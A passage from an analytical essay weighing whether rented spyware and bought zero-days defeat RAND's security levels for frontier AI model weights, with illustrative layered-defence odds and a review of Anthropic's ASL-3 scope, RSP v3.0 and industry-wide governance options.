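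This is the best argument that buying tools undermines RAND's categories, but it also applies to the leading states, whose operations start with tools already paid for. RAND's $10 million is what an OC4 operation can spend on top of its existing infrastructure. The fair comparison is therefore between the Pegasus licence and that infrastructure, of which the licence provides only the part that gets into phones.

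### "Security built for the lower category then fails"

Whether rented tools defeat security built against weaker attackers depends on the developer's security level. RAND's second level consists mainly of standard good practice, applied everywhere. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. A government that controls an employee's laptop is in much the same position as an insider, so there is good reason to think rented tools would defeat the security of a developer at level 2.

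Real companies may well be close to that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers might already have the measures in their two lowest levels, and describe the third as a bigger step.

Level 3 is different because RAND tells developers at that level to assume that an attacker may have zero-days, be an insider, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. RAND therefore designed this level for attackers with the kind of tools a mid-tier state can buy. The $1 million OC3 budget would also have covered the first exploit that Project Raven bought for Karma, at about $750,000. A developer that meets this standard should have some defence against an attacker that buys its tools.

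The objection may still hold at level 3. RAND cites Operation Triangulation, in which attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. If their phones can be hacked, so can those of an AI developer's staff. The weights should still be safe if they can't be reached from a phone, but a conversation about a new training method would not be.

#### How layers change the odds

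RAND also expects a developer to have two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker normally has a 10% chance of getting past each layer, and that a bought exploit raises the chance to 60% for one layer. An attacker with exploits for every layer would have a 60% chance at each.

| Attacker | Two layers | Four layers |
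|---|---|---|
| No bought exploit | 1% | 0.01% |
| One bought exploit | 6% | 0.06% |
| Exploits for every layer | 36% | 13% |

With one exploit, the attacker is six times as likely to succeed in either case but still usually fails. An attacker with many zero-days can get past several layers of defence in turn, which is why RAND distinguishes sharply between having 2 zero-days and having 50. In practice, layers are rarely fully independent. If a single administrator's account controls two layers, hacking one laptop may be enough to get past both.

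RAND's experts disagreed about the higher security levels. Some thought the third level would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the leading states. They agreed much more about what attackers up to OC3 can do and about ordinary digital attacks such as phishing, so the scores for what a mid-tier state can buy are among the more reliable ones. Opinions differed widely on access to zero-days at scale and on spies and physical break-ins.

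So the third step holds at level 2, and at higher levels for secrets that employees carry with them. It is probably wrong about any single buyer when the weights are behind a well-built level 3 defence.

### "Such security therefore denies little"

Even if each buyer would probably fail, one of several might succeed. If ten mid-tier states each have a 6% chance of getting past two layers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%. Without the bought exploits, it would be about 10%. A successful thief could sell or publish the weights, and the developer could not take them back. Someone who worries about even one hostile government getting the model should take the objection seriously, but it is a better argument for adding layers than for giving up on them, because with four layers the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 0.6%.

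The ten attempts would not be fully independent. States that rent from the same vendor may use the same exploit, so discovering it once could stop several attempts. Ten governments are also unlikely to try, since most spyware customers are more interested in their own dissidents and could lose their licence for attacking an American developer.

The objection also doesn't account for attackers who don't buy tools or hire hackers. RAND describes how Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other large companies by deceiving employees and hijacking phone numbers. Security that stops such a group protects the model from a great many people, even if Saudi Arabia can rent tools that defeat it.

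How much this protection helps depends on what the developer fears. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that he worries most about somebody using a stolen model to do something terrible. Keeping out poorly equipped attackers is very useful against a terrorist group that wants help with a biological weapon, but much less useful against a rival government seeking an economic or military advantage, because governments can afford better tools.

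Defences against stronger attackers build on defences against weaker ones. RAND generally recommends finishing one level before spending heavily on the next. In 2024 it considered level 5 not yet achievable. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes how special facilities for running finished models could reach that level. They would use data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, and would accept limited connections and fixed software. A developer that rejected everything short of level 5 would leave its models poorly protected until it could build something similar.

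The conclusion is therefore too strong. Rented tools make lower-level security less valuable against governments, especially at level 2, but it still keeps out most other attackers and makes attacks by governments harder.

### Which attackers developers say they defend against

Anthropic came close to adopting the position that is the target of this objection. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities, included a security standard called ASL-3. The standard covered state-sponsored hackers who used broad, untargeted methods, but not state programmes that singled out Anthropic, for example with a novel chain of attacks or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that had a state's resources or backing and could build new attack chains with zero-days.

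Anthropic excluded such attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not simply because they are too hard to stop. The company has said that its related ASL-3 rules for releasing models dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons, and with attackers of "relatively modest resources and expertise". That makes it easier to justify excluding a state that already has a weapons programme than a mid-tier state without one. Anthropic's reasoning also does not address the commercial or military value of a stolen model.

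The ASL-3 standard would have covered generic phishing emails that a mid-tier state sent to thousands of companies. If the same state had rented Pegasus to target an Anthropic researcher, the attack would have fallen outside the standard because it was part of a state programme targeting the company, no matter who had written the exploit. An attack by a hack-for-hire firm is harder to classify, because Anthropic might not know that a government was paying. ASL-3 therefore did not promise to stop every attacker except China and Russia.

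#### What replaced the standard

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It centres on a roadmap for safety work, regular risk reports and industry-wide recommendations, and moves the notes on the old safety levels to an appendix. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that it would fall behind less careful companies if it slowed down alone.

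The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the ASL-3 measures should continue to apply to all of Anthropic's models, and that security must now also protect against insiders. The policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's fourth security level. A company that reached that level should be able to stop a mid-tier state with a spyware licence from stealing its model weights.

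A company can recommend level 4 to the industry without having reached it. The risk reports could eventually show how far Anthropic has got, but the policy allows it to redact them, and a company has good reason not to publish the details of its defences. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of these reports, and the reviewers might be able to check details withheld from the public.

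#### The rest of the industry

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their security commitments separately, so theirs can't be inferred from Anthropic's list of attackers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) says that inconsistent approaches and competitive pressure raise doubts about whether voluntary commitments are enough. A government could exploit that inconsistency by attacking the developer with the weakest security.

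Mitch and colleagues compare four ways of improving security across the industry. They expect the least from industry self-regulation with some government help. Standards enforced by the US government would be the most demanding, and they are the only option the paper credits with defending against nation-state threats. Congress would have to pass new legislation, and the standards would probably cost developers the most.
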